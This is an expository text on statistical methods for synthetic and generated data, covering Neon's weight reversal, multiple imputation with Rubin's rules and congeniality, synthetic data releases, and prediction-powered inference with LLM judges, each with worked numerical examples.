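The correction increases the mean squared error, because multiplying the estimate by 1.1 increases the error from random variation by more than it reduces the error from bias. Shrinking the estimate towards the refits lowers the mean squared error slightly, but only when many refits are averaged. A single refit has a mean squared error of 3,601. The last column reverses the order, because a curve that is too narrow gives very low probabilities to real observations in its tails. Most generative models train on a score like the one in that column.

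### Neon: the same step with an image generator

Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, apply a similar reversal to neural networks that generate images. They start from a trained generator with weights $\theta_r$, let it produce images, and briefly fine-tune it on them, which gives weights $\theta_s$ and usually worse images. Then they discard the fine-tuned model and move the original weights the other way, with a positive number $w$ setting how far:

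$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_r + w\,(\theta_r-\theta_s).$$

They measure quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are standard datasets of photographs, and FFHQ is a dataset of faces.

| Generator and dataset | FID before | FID after | Images generated for training | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
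| xAR-L, ImageNet | 1.28 | 1.02 | 750,000 | 0.36% |
| VAR-d16, ImageNet | 3.30 | 2.01 | 750,000 | 0.64% |
| EDM-VP, FFHQ | 2.39 | 1.12 | 18,000 | 0.85% |
| EDM-VP, CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | 1.38 | 6,000 | 1.75% |
| Flow matching, CIFAR-10 | 3.50 | 2.32 | 25,000 | 3.2% |

The score of 1.02 was a record for ImageNet at that image size, and xAR-L reached 1.05 with only 1,000 generated images. In another test, a generator trained on 30,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs and then treated with Neon scored 1.87, almost as good as the 1.85 that an untreated generator scored after training on all 50,000.

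The percentages cover only the fine-tuning. They exclude generating the images and searching for $w$, for which Alemohammad and colleagues produced 10,000 images per candidate setting and compared them with statistics of real images. So although Neon needs no new real data for training, they still used real data to choose how far to move. For some generators, they also searched over the guidance strength, which controls how strongly the sampler pushes an image towards the requested category. This mattered a great deal for VAR-d16, where Neon improved the FID only to 3.01 with guidance left at its old setting.

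Their explanation starts with the sampler, the procedure that generates images from a trained network. Common samplers favour outputs that have high probability under the model, so a dog-picture generator produces typical dogs too often and unusual ones too rarely. Fine-tuning on these pictures strengthens the preference, and reversing that step weakens it. Measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. As $w$ rose, the generated images covered more of the variety in the real ones, up to a point, while a smaller share looked realistic. Fine-tuning on corrupted real photographs and reversing that step brought no gain.

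With $w=1$ the formula becomes $2\theta_r - \theta_s$, which has the form of the bootstrap correction, twice the original minus the refit. Awan and Cai's adjustment for synthetic files also has this form, and they describe it as one step of an iterative bootstrap with a single simulated dataset. Neither Alemohammad and colleagues nor Goyal and Yadav (2026), who reply to them in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?*, mention the bootstrap.

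Unlike Neon's short fine-tuning, a bootstrap refit repeats the whole estimation on a dataset of the original size. Its average shift therefore measures the estimator's bias, and the right multiple to subtract is 1. In Neon, the size of the shift depends on the learning rate and the number of updates, so a weight of 1 has no special meaning. Alemohammad and colleagues chose weights from 0.6 to 3.6.

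The shift that Neon reverses comes largely from the sampler's distortion of the model's distribution, whereas the bootstrap's shift arises even with a perfect sampler, because each refit uses only $n$ values. If a sampler reproduced the model's distribution exactly and supplied unlimited draws, a model trained by maximum likelihood would already fit those draws as well as possible, so fine-tuning on them would not change it.

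### When reversing the step helps

Alemohammad and colleagues offered a proof that reversal improves any sufficiently good model whose sampler favours high-probability outputs. Goyal and Yadav show that the proof has a gap, and a normal distribution provides a counterexample. If the sampler raises the model's density to a power $\alpha>1$ and rescales it to integrate to 1, a normal distribution with variance $v$ produces samples with variance $v/\alpha$. Because training on these samples always narrows the model, reversal always widens it.

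Let the true variance be 100 and $\alpha=1.25$. A model with variance 80 produces samples with variance 64, and reversal moves the model's variance up from 80 towards 100. A model with variance 120 produces samples with variance 96. Ordinary training on these samples would bring the model closer to the truth, but reversal pushes it further away. The sampler is the same in both cases, and reversal can make the model worse however close it is to the truth. The original proof assumed that outputs with high probability under the current model are also the ones whose probability it overestimates. A model whose variance is too large instead overestimates the probability of outlying values.

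For normal models in $d$ dimensions, Goyal and Yadav derive an exact criterion. Let $\Sigma$ be the model's covariance matrix, which holds the variances and covariances of its variables, and $\Sigma_\star$ the true one. Widening the model equally in all directions means replacing $\Sigma$ with $e^a\Sigma$ for a small positive $a$. The expected loss, apart from a constant, is

$$\tfrac12\left[\log\det\Sigma + ad + e^{-a}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_\star)\right],$$

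and its slope at $a=0$ is $\tfrac12\left[d-\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_\star)\right]$. Reversal of this kind therefore improves the model exactly when

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_\star) > d.$$

If the variables are uncorrelated, the trace is the sum of the ratios of true to modelled variance. A variable with half its true variance in the model contributes 2, and one with double contributes 0.5. Their sum is 2.5, more than $d=2$, so underestimating a variance raises the trace more than overestimating it by the same factor lowers it.

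That asymmetry is why reversal reliably helps in high dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ observations of $d$ variables is too narrow in some directions and too wide in others. If $d/n$ stays near a fraction $\gamma$ below 1 as both grow, the average ratio approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$. With 50 variables and 100 observations, that is about 2, well above the threshold of 1, even though each estimated variance is correct on average. If the number of variables stays fixed while the data grow, the chance that reversal helps tends to one half. Regularisation, often done by adding a constant to every variance, can also remove the advantage. Once that constant exceeds $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ of the true variance, a third in this example, widening the model further makes it worse.

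Goyal and Yadav used small diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps, to test how the model's position matters. They trained 30 pairs on two-dimensional data, shrinking the covariance to 0.8 times its true value for one model in each pair and increasing it to 1.2 times for the other. The same reversal procedure improved all 30 narrow models and harmed all 30 wide ones.

The samples can visibly improve even when the model does not. Suppose the true variance is 100, the model's variance is 105, and the sampler with $\alpha=1.25$ produces samples with variance 84. Reversal might raise the model's variance to 115 and the samples' variance to 92, which brings the samples closer to the truth while moving the model further from it. Goyal and Yadav call this **sampler compensation**, as opposed to **model correction**, in which the model itself gets closer to the truth.

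They found compensation in practice. In each of four test conditions, reversal improved the samples from all 30 models. To judge the models themselves, they sampled from the same networks with a much finer sampler that did not favour probable outputs. Under this sampler, 16 or 17 of the 30 models were significantly worse after reversal. In a separate experiment, they held 30 slightly too wide models and their reversal directions fixed and varied only the number of sampling steps in the evaluation. Reversal helped every model at 10 steps and harmed every model at 980.

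FID measures the quality of the images, not of the underlying model, so Neon's results could reflect either mechanism. Nobody has yet separated the two in large image generators. Compensation is good enough for a developer who will keep using the same sampler, but if the developer later switches to a more accurate sampler, the treated generator could be worse than the original.

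## When does filling in missing values with model draws help?

Multiple imputation, unlike the parametric bootstrap, uses real and generated values together. This can make an average more precise than dropping incomplete records would, because it keeps the real values in those records.

### What incomplete records add

Suppose 1,000 pupils take a short test, and 100 of them, chosen at random, also sit a long exam. If everyone sat the exam, the results would have a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.8 with the test scores. An analyst wants to estimate the mean exam result. The 100 complete records alone give an estimate with a variance of 1.

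The imputer fits a straight line that predicts exam results from test scores, then fills in a result for each of the other 900 pupils by adding random scatter to the line's prediction. Over many repetitions the scatter averages out, and the mean exam result in the completed data approaches the line's prediction for the average test score of all 1,000 pupils.

The test scores account for $0.8^2$, or 64 percent, of the variance in exam results. That is 64 out of 100, and the other 36 is scatter around the line. Only the 100 complete records help to average out the scatter, but all 1,000 records help to average out the part that goes with the test scores. The variance of the estimate is therefore

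$$\frac{36}{100}+\frac{64}{1000}=0.424.$$

With $n$ complete records out of $N$, a correlation of $\rho$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the general formula for a correct model and large samples is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\right].$$

Here the bracket is $1-0.64\times0.9=0.424$, so 100 exam results combined with the short-test scores give the same precision as about 236 exam results alone. If the correlation were 0.5, the equivalent number would be 129, and if it were zero, there would be no gain. Giving the short test to more pupils would lower the bracket, but never below 0.36, because the scatter around the line remains.

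The gain comes from the 900 real test scores. The analyst could have read the same estimate off the fitted line without any draws.

Whether filling in missing values helps also depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. If the analyst wants to know how exam results depend on test scores, and the straight-line model is correct, the 900 records without exam results add nothing, because a test score alone carries no information about the line. Refitting the line to the completed data gives the same line on average. This matters in machine learning, where the task is usually to predict the label from the input.

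### Why the values are missing

The lottery makes the exam results **missing completely at random**, which means that the chance of a value being missing has nothing to do with any of the data. Imputation also works under a weaker condition. Values are **missing at random** if the chance may depend on what the analyst can observe, but not on the missing values themselves once the observed ones are known. Murray (2018), in *Multiple Imputation*, puts this formally. The probability of the pattern of blanks that actually occurred,

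$$\Pr(R=r \mid Y_{\text{obs}},\,Y_{\text{mis}}),$$

must be the same for every possible set of missing values $Y_{\text{mis}}$. If it is not, the values are **missing not at random**.

Suppose the school admits only pupils from the top half of the short test to the exam. The results are then missing at random, because admission depends only on the test scores. The 100 pupils who sit the exam average about 56.4, which is 6.4 points too high, but the line still gives the right answer on average. However, the imputer has to extend the line to pupils with lower test scores than any who sat the exam, which raises the variance to about 1.05. The result also depends on the line being straight in the lower half of the test, where there are no exam results to check it against.

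Suppose instead that pupils who feel unprepared stay away, so that those who sit the exam do 3 points better than absent pupils with the same test score would have done. The results are then missing not at random. The imputer gives the 900 absent pupils 3 points too many each, so the estimate is 2.7 points too high. Its mean squared error is about 7.7, the same as for an estimate from 13 randomly chosen exam results. Discarding the incomplete records would also give a biased estimate.

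The data cannot show whether this has happened, because the evidence would be in the missing results. Murray recommends large imputation models partly because it is more plausible that values are missing at random when the imputer accounts for more observed variables. The imputer can also build an explicit assumption into the model, for example by lowering every filled-in result by 3 points, and check how much the conclusion changes.

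### Rubin's rules

Suppose an imputer completes a different dataset five times and the analyst gets the estimates 10.2, 9.6, 10.9, 10.0 and 9.3. The usual formula gives each of them a variance of 0.5. Rubin's rules combine $M$ such results in three steps:

1. Average the estimates, which gives 10.0.
2. Average the variances, which gives the within-imputation variance $\bar U=0.5$, and compute the variance of the estimates around their average, which gives the between-imputation variance $B=1.5/4=0.375$.
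3. Add them up as

$$T=\bar U+\left(1+\frac1M\right)B=0.5+1.2\times0.375=0.95.$$

The within-imputation variance is the uncertainty that would remain if nothing were missing. The between-imputation variance is the uncertainty due to the missing values, and the extra $B/M$ accounts for the limited number of completed datasets. The standard error is 0.97, but an analyst with only one of the five datasets would report 0.71, because a single dataset does not show that the filled-in values could have been different.

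Missing values account for $0.45/0.95$, or 47 percent, of the total variance. According to *Why and when multiple imputation works*, a section of a textbook on the method, a share above 50 percent means the result depends more on the imputation model than on the analyst's own model.

The between-imputation variance is right only if the imputer also allows for uncertainty about the model. In the school example, the imputer knows the line only from 100 pupils. Murray explains that using the same best-fitting line for every completed dataset understates the uncertainty. To avoid this, the imputer draws a new line for each dataset from those that are plausible given the complete records, then draws the missing results around it. The table shows the results for the school example with and without this step.

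| Completed datasets | Actual variance of the estimate | Variance the analyst reports | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, best-fitting line | 0.46 | 0.10 | 64% |
| One, freshly drawn line | 0.75 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Many, same best-fitting line | 0.42 | 0.13 | 73% |
| Many, new line each time | 0.42 | 0.42 | 95% |

Drawing a new line for each dataset makes each one less accurate, but it is useful because the differences between datasets then show how uncertain the line is. With five datasets, the estimate is as precise as one from 205 exam results, and with 50 it is as precise as one from 232. People traditionally created three to ten datasets, but the textbook now suggests numbers like 50.

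If the imputer entered the line's predictions without adding random scatter, the mean would be right, but the filled-in results would be too close together. The share of pupils above 60 would come out at 11 percent instead of 16.

### When the imputer and the analyst disagree

In the last row of the table, the reported variance agrees with the actual one. Rubin's rules achieve this when the imputer and the analyst make compatible assumptions, which is not guaranteed if a statistical agency fills in the blanks and outside researchers analyse the file. Meng (1994), in *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input*, introduced the term "uncongenial" for pairs that do not fit together. His definition uses Bayesian models, which treat the unknown quantity as random and update its distribution when data arrive. The updated distribution is the posterior. An imputation model and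 an analysis are **congenial** if some Bayesian model meets two conditions:

1. For every possible complete dataset, the analyst's estimate and variance equal the posterior mean and variance of the target.
2. Given the observed data, the model predicts the missing values with exactly the same probabilities as the imputer's model.

Rubin's rules then follow from two identities of probability theory. If $\theta$ is the target,

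$$\mathbb{E}(\theta\mid \text{obs})=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}(\theta\mid\text{complete})\mid\text{obs}\big],$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta\mid \text{obs})=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\theta\mid\text{complete})\mid\text{obs}\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}(\theta\mid\text{complete})\mid\text{obs}\big].$$

Under condition 1, the analyst's estimates and variances can replace the inner terms, and under condition 2, the outer averages can be taken over the imputer's draws. The right-hand sides then become the average estimate and the sum of the within- and between-imputation variances. The analyst therefore gets the correct result for incomplete data using only methods for complete data.

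An imputer and an analyst can be uncongenial even when they share a model. Xie and Meng (2017), in *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective*, give an example in which both assume a normal distribution. The pair is congenial if the analyst takes the mean, but not if the analyst takes the median to guard against outliers, because the median is the natural estimate under a different distribution. Xie and Meng consider uncongeniality the rule rather than the exception.

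### What the imputer knows and leaves out

An imputer who knows more than the analyst can improve the analyst's result. Suppose two schools have 100 pupils each, and in each school a random half of the exam results are missing. The schools have the same true mean, and the imputer knows this and fills in the blanks from the pooled results. The analyst does not know it and estimates each school's mean separately. With a standard deviation of 10, Xie and Meng's formulas give the following variances for one school's mean:

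| Estimate for one school | Actual variance | Variance the analyst reports |
|---|---|---|
| The school's 50 real results | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Multiple imputation | 1.25 | 1.75 |

The analyst's own model cannot do better than 2.00 with 50 results. Statisticians call the improvement beyond that limit **superefficiency**. The filled-in values contain information from the other school, and the analyst benefits from that information without knowing about it. Rubin's rules overstate the variance here, but the interval is still narrower than the analyst's own and covers the true mean about 98 percent of the time.

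The same imputation does harm if the schools differ. Each school's mean is three-quarters its own real results and one-quarter the other school's. A true difference of 4 points pulls each mean 1 point towards the other school and raises the mean squared error to 2.25, so the analyst would have done better to ignore the filled-in values. The estimated difference between the schools is only 2 points, because half of the results come from a model in which the schools do not differ.

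If a model omits a relation between variables, the filled-in values generally do not contain it, and the relation in the completed data weakens in proportion to the share of missing values. If the imputer in the earlier example had ignored the short test when filling in the 900 exam results, the correlation in the completed data would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.08. *Some dangers, some do's and some don'ts*, from the same textbook, recommends including the outcome of the later analysis in the imputation model and making the model no more restrictive than necessary. Sometimes the imputer needs to preserve a more specific relation. In a simulated example in *The Role of Congeniality in Multiple Imputation for Doubly Robust Causal Estimation* (2025), the effect of an exposure depends on a third variable, and about 20 percent of that variable's values are missing. The paper fills them in separately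 for exposed and unexposed people, so that the two groups can keep different patterns.

A more general imputation model reduces precision somewhat but protects against errors that the analyst cannot see. Xie and Meng describe an analyst who wants to estimate the average income of Asian Americans from a survey. Income and willingness to respond both depend on whether people were born in the United States, but the public file omits place of birth. The imputer knows it and fills in incomes separately for the two groups. The analyst can then estimate the overall average correctly, which would be impossible using only the observed incomes in the public file.

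### Intervals for uncongenial pairs

Rubin's rules can also understate the uncertainty, even when the imputer's model is correct and the analyst's method is valid for complete data. For example, suppose someone weighs an object 50 times on a crude scale with a standard deviation of 10 and 50 times on a perfect scale. The perfect scale's readings are lost, but the imputer knows they all equalled the true weight. For each completed dataset, the imputer draws a plausible weight given the crude readings and enters it 50 times. The analyst knows nothing about the scales and averages all 100 rows.

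The within-imputation and between-imputation variances are both 0.5, so Rubin's rules give a total variance of 1.0. But the average still depends only on the 50 crude readings, and its actual variance is 2.0, so a nominal 95 percent interval covers the true value only about 83 percent of the time. The cause is the analyst's equal weighting, which would waste most of the information in the perfect readings even if they were available.

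Xie and Meng prove that two simple rules are safe in large samples for any degree of uncongeniality. The analyst can double the variance from Rubin's rules. For a single number, the analyst can instead add the within- and between-imputation standard errors, which never gives a wider interval:

$$\sqrt{\bar U}+\sqrt{B}.$$

In the weighing example, both rules give the correct variance of 2.0, so a less cautious version of either would give too small a variance there. For the five estimates that averaged 10.0, the standard error rises from 0.97 to 1.38 with doubling, and to 1.35 with the sum, after Murray's allowance for having only five datasets.

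The proofs assume that the imputer's and the analyst's model families both contain the truth, and that the imputer's includes the reason values are missing. The rules widen an interval without moving its centre, so they don't correct a biased estimate. For example, if unprepared pupils skip the exam and the estimate is therefore 2.7 points too high, doubling the variance raises coverage from about 1 percent to about 8 percent. Murray cites Jerome Reiter's observation that biased imputations cause very low coverage in practice more often than a faulty variance formula does.

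Bartlett and Hughes (2020), in *Bootstrap inference for multiple imputation under uncongeniality and misspecification*, tested Rubin's rules in simulated studies. In one, a clinical trial had 250 patients per group and was missing half of its outcomes. When the imputation and analysis models agreed, the intervals covered the true treatment effect in 95.1 percent of 10,000 trials. When the imputer correctly assumed that patients who left the treatment group then fared like the control group, coverage rose to 99.8 percent because the intervals were much too wide. In a simulation based on a study of young adults, both models used the wrong assumption that measurements varied equally among men and women. Coverage dropped to 91.3 percent, although the estimates had almost no bias.

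Bartlett and Hughes recommend resampling the incomplete data and then imputing each resampled dataset. This brought coverage close to 95 percent in all of these cases. In the trial with the extra assumption, it also shortened the intervals by well over a third. The method takes more computing, and it still requires an estimate that approaches the true value as the data grow.

### When every record is synthetic

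Rubin's own combining rule does not work for the files of imputed people that he proposed releasing. Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin (2003), in *Multiple imputation for statistical disclosure limitation*, gave a different one. If an agency releases $M$ synthetic files, $b$ is the variance between their estimates and $\bar v$ is the average variance within them, the rule is

$$T=\left(1+\frac1M\right)b-\bar v.$$

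Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2016), in *Practical data synthesis for large samples*, explain the minus sign. Suppose the agency has the 100 observations from the running example, whose average has a variance of 1. For each of five files, it draws a plausible mean from a distribution centred on 50.8 with a variance of 1, then draws 100 values around that mean, which adds another 1 to the variance of the file's average. The variance between the files' averages is therefore about 2. The variance calculated within a file, which is 1, measures only the error from drawing its 100 values, so subtracting it leaves the uncertainty in the real data. The rule gives $1.2\times2-1=1.4$, which is the correct variance for the average of the five files. Rubin's rules would add the 1 and give 3.4.

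With more files, the variance approaches 1, the variance of the original estimate, but never goes below it. The minus sign also means the formula can give a negative variance. In this example that happens about one time in five with only five files, because $b$ is then a rough estimate.

Raab and colleagues show that the agency often does not need to draw new parameters. If the real data are a simple random sample, the synthetic files are the same size as the real one, and the analyst would use the same method on either, the agency can generate every file from the best-fitting model. The variance is then $\bar v(1+1/M)$, or $1.2\bar v$ with five files. This rule also works with a single file, where it gives $2\bar v$, the doubling that Awan and Cai found. Reiter derived another rule for files in which only some values are synthetic.

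All of these formulas assume that the real data came from the model that generated the synthetic data. Decruyenaere and colleagues tested neural-network generators, whose errors shrink more slowly as the training data grow. They simulated patients with five variables: age, disease stage, a biomarker, therapy and death. They drew 200 real datasets at each of several sizes, trained generators on them, and sampled synthetic datasets of the same size. The table shows results for Synthpop, which was given the correct pattern of dependence between the variables, and for CTGAN, which had to learn it.

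| Result from synthetic data | Generator | 50 records | 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of mean age too small by | Synthpop | 40% | 27% |
| | CTGAN | 46% | 79% |
| Average error in the effect of age on death | Synthpop | +19% | +2% |
| | CTGAN | −96% | −98% |

Even with a correct model, the usual standard error would be about 29 percent too small, so Synthpop behaves much as the theory predicts. With CTGAN, the understatement gets worse with more data, because the standard error from the analyst's formula shrinks faster than the actual error. With 5,000 records, a nominal 95 percent interval for mean age would contain the true mean only about 32 percent of the time, even if the estimate were unbiased. The correction from the earlier census example kept the rate of false findings near 5 percent for the conventional generators but not for the neural ones.

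CTGAN also removed almost all of the effect of age on death, as an imputation model that omits a relation would. Decruyenaere and colleagues suggest that their tuning may have contributed, because it scored how well the generator matched each variable separately, not the relations between them. They did not test diffusion models or language models, but they expect similar problems there.

Turner and colleagues conclude that statistical agencies cannot currently release a synthetic file that is reliable for every analysis. An agency could check each planned analysis against the real data, but then it might as well release the results from the real data instead. Synthetic files can still save time for a specific purpose. In a collaboration between Australian and Canadian hospitals that Turner and colleagues describe, an analysis of synthetic data took one month to set up. An arrangement that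 analysed the real data where they were stored took a year and a half, and the two analyses gave consistent results.

### A laboratory as the imputer

A laboratory that generates data is like an imputer, and another that trains on the data is like an analyst. The comparison works best when a model writes answers to real questions, because each question is then a real record with its answer missing. The receiving laboratory can gain from knowledge it doesn't have, just as the analyst gained from the other school's results. But if the generating model misses a relationship, that relationship will look too weak in the data, and the receiving laboratory may have no way to notice.

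Training on model outputs usually accounts for less uncertainty than multiple imputation does. Multiple imputation draws new parameters for each completed dataset, but a laboratory usually generates everything with one fixed model. Sampling many answers to a question shows how much that model's answers vary, but not how much they would change if the model had learned from other data. Training on several synthetic datasets from separately fitted generators would come closer to multiple imputation. Even researchers who work on missing data often impute only once. *Learning Causal Normalizing Flows from Incomplete Data via Observed-Data Likelihood* (2026) used a single imputation for every imputation method in its main experiments. It also notes that congeniality is required only when imputation and learning are separate steps, and it avoids the issue by fitting one model directly to the observed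 values.

Imputation theory is mostly about producing intervals with the right coverage, whereas a laboratory training on model outputs wants a model that performs tasks well. A wider interval can correctly reflect an analyst's uncertainty, but widening it doesn't correct the mistakes a model has learned from the generator. The theory's guarantees also require a correct imputation model, and nobody can assume that a language model meets this requirement.

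Finally, the questions a laboratory lacks answers to are rarely a random sample. Mathematics problems without a known solution tend to be harder than those with one, so if a generator learned only from solved problems, its accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on unsolved ones. Real answers to even a few of the hard problems would reveal the difference in accuracy, and a suitable method could use them to correct the generated answers to the rest.

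## How can a few real labels correct many generated ones?

An analyst with real labels for a random sample of cases can measure how far off the generated labels are in that sample and correct the rest accordingly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Unlike multiple imputation, which relies on the imputation model being right, their method allows the model to be wrong and uses the real labels to measure its error.

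Suppose 1,000 pupils, a random sample from a large population, each write an essay. Examiners mark 100 of the essays, chosen by lottery, and a language model marks all 1,000. The analyst wants the average mark that examiners would give in the whole population. That average is 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The model's marks have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8 with the examiners' marks, but they are 2 points too high on average, or 0.2 standard deviations. The analyst knows none of this and proceeds as follows:

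1. Average the model's marks for the 900 essays that no examiner has seen. Suppose this gives 52.1.
2. Compare the two sets of marks on the other 100 essays. Suppose the model's average is 52.9 and the examiners' is 50.8, so the model is 2.1 points too generous.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first, which gives 50.0.

With $n$ labelled cases, $N$ unlabelled ones (marked with a tilde), real labels $Y$ and generated labels $f(X)$, the estimate is

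$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big).$$

The first average has expected value $\mathbb{E}f(X)$ and the second has expected value $\mathbb{E}f(X)-\mathbb{E}Y$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $\mathbb{E}Y$, whatever $f$ is. Even a model that gave the best essays the lowest marks would produce an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate.

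### How much weight the generated labels should get

The same estimate can be written as the examiners' average plus an adjustment:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar f_{\text{labelled}}),\qquad \lambda=1.$$

The model gave the 100 essays drawn in the lottery marks that were 0.8 points higher on average than those of the other 900. The examiners therefore probably saw slightly better essays than usual, and their average should be adjusted down. The model's tendency to mark too high raises both averages in the bracket, so it cancels out. The bracket is zero on average, so any fixed weight $\lambda$ keeps the estimate unbiased.

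Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose the weight that minimises the variance, which is

$$\frac1n\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)+\lambda^2\left(1+\frac nN\right)\operatorname{Var}(f)\right].$$

This is a quadratic in $\lambda$ with its minimum at

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

In the example, $\lambda^*=80/(1.11\times100)=0.72$ and the estimate becomes $50.8-0.72\times0.8=50.2$. The variance is 0.424, the same as for the pupils with short-test scores, because the formula for partly labelled data applies with the model's mark in place of the test score. The table compares this with the alternatives, and its last column shows what happens if the model's marks are unrelated to the examiners'.

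| Estimate of the average mark | Mean squared error | Effective sample size | Mean squared error if the correlation is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examiners' marks alone | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Model's marks fill the 900 gaps, no correction | 3.34 | 30 | 3.34 |
| Corrected, weight 1 | 0.51 | 196 | 2.11 |
| Corrected, best weight | 0.42 | 236 | 1.00 |

Filling the gaps without a correction makes the average 1.8 points too high, and that bias alone adds 3.24 to the squared error. Divided by the outcome's variance, the squared errors are 0.010 for real labels alone, at least 0.032 for uncorrected filling-in and about 0.0042 for the tuned correction. The usual 95 percent interval around the uncorrected estimate would almost never contain the true average.

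With weight 1, a poor generator does harm. In this example, the correction beats the examiners' marks alone only if the correlation exceeds 0.56. In one test with 100 labels in *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), using the real labels alone gave about a third of the squared error of the weight-1 version. Tuning the weight avoids this, because the best weight for a useless generator is zero. But the analyst has to estimate the weight from the same few labels, so tuning is guaranteed to do no harm only in large samples. If the marks are normally distributed and the generator is useless, estimating the weight adds about 1 percent to the squared error with 100 labels and about 11 percent with 10.

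Survey statisticians have long known the version with weight 1 as the difference estimator. Augmented inverse propensity weighting, which comes from work on missing data, corresponds to a weight of $N/(n+N)$ for an average, or 0.9 here. These methods belong to semiparametric statistics, which estimates a quantity of interest without assuming a full model of the data. Older methods usually fit the prediction model as part of the analysis, whereas Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic treat the generator as a black box that someone else has trained. They show that if the generator predicts well enough, the tuned estimate reaches the lowest large-sample variance any method could achieve. For an average, the generated labels only need to be a straight-line function of the best possible predictions. When the labels need a more complicated adjustment, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* uses the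 real labels to recalibrate the generated ones, then averages the recalibrated labels over all cases.

### What the correction assumes

The labelled cases must be a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Suppose the examiners choose the longest essays instead of a random sample, and the model overrates those essays by 5 points but the rest by only 2. With weight 1, the analyst subtracts 5 points instead of 2 for the remaining essays, so their estimate is 3 points too low. Likewise, a laboratory that wants to correct generated answers to unsolved mathematics problems needs real answers to a random sample of those problems.

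The generator must also not be trained on the labels used to measure its errors. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised the examiners' 100 marks reproduces them perfectly, so the measured error is zero and the correction disappears, although the model may still mark every other essay 2 points too high. An analyst who has to train the generator on the same labels can split them in half, train on one half and measure the error on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results.

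Some real labels are necessary. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) considers language models that compare pairs of answers and tend to favor, for example, the more elaborate one. If more elaborate answers win more often, we cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether those answers are better or the model is biased toward elaboration. Separating the two requires an assumption, which a few trusted labels can test.

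### How many real labels a model can save

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade the answers of another. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many real labels a corrected judge can save. They consider scores that are either right or wrong, for both the truth and the judge's verdict. The best saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two. With unlimited verdicts, the effective sample size grows by a factor of

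$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

and no unbiased method can do better if the real labels come from a simple random sample.

Their main theorem is that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model. The factor is then at most two, so a judge can reduce the number of real labels needed by at most half. If the judge makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit on the factor rises to $2/\varepsilon$.

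For example, if a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, a judge that approves every answer is right 90 percent of the time, but its verdicts are useless because they are always the same. Another judge rejects all the wrong answers and a ninth of the right ones. It is also right 90 percent of the time, but its $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. A high rate of agreement with the truth is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a judge can save.

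Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for real models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. It stayed below two except when the strongest judges of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, it sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but it was still below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so the limit applies equally to newer pairs.

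The limit does not cover tasks where judging an answer is much easier than producing it. It also doesn't apply to the essays, because they are marked on a scale and nobody is comparing the marker's skill with the pupils'. With a correlation of 0.8 and unlimited generated marks, the factor for the essays would be 2.8.

Halving the cost of labelling is still useful, and without a correction the results can be badly wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a weak model's answers serve as the answer key for a two-choice test, and every evaluated model is right wherever the weak model is right, the ranking is exactly reversed, because better models disagree with the key more often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one. The judge's error rates may differ between the two models, so a correction measured on one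 model's answers may be wrong for the other's.

### Annotation by language models

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used language models to judge which of two chatbots gave the better answer, then corrected the resulting estimates with human labels for 10 percent of the comparisons. Without correction, the judges' errors carried over into the estimates. PPI++ and two related methods gave 90 percent intervals that contained the true value close to 90 percent of the time for every judge and dataset. Their intervals were about a third as wide as those from the Rogan–Gladen method, an older correction that uses the judge's estimated error rates.

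Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, also included texts that a model had written. In one task, they estimated how much expressions of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", affect how polite an online request seems. People had labelled a small share of the requests. GPT-4o labelled all of them, then wrote a new request based on each real one and labelled that too.

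Each invented text must be linked to a real one, because the method compares two estimates of the same regression coefficient. One uses only the invented texts modelled on human-labelled requests, and the other uses all the invented texts. The difference between them measures how unusual the human-labelled requests happen to be, like the difference between 52.9 and 52.1 in the essay example. The method then adjusts the estimate from the human labels according to how strongly the errors in the two kinds of data are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, the adjustment shrinks to zero in large samples.

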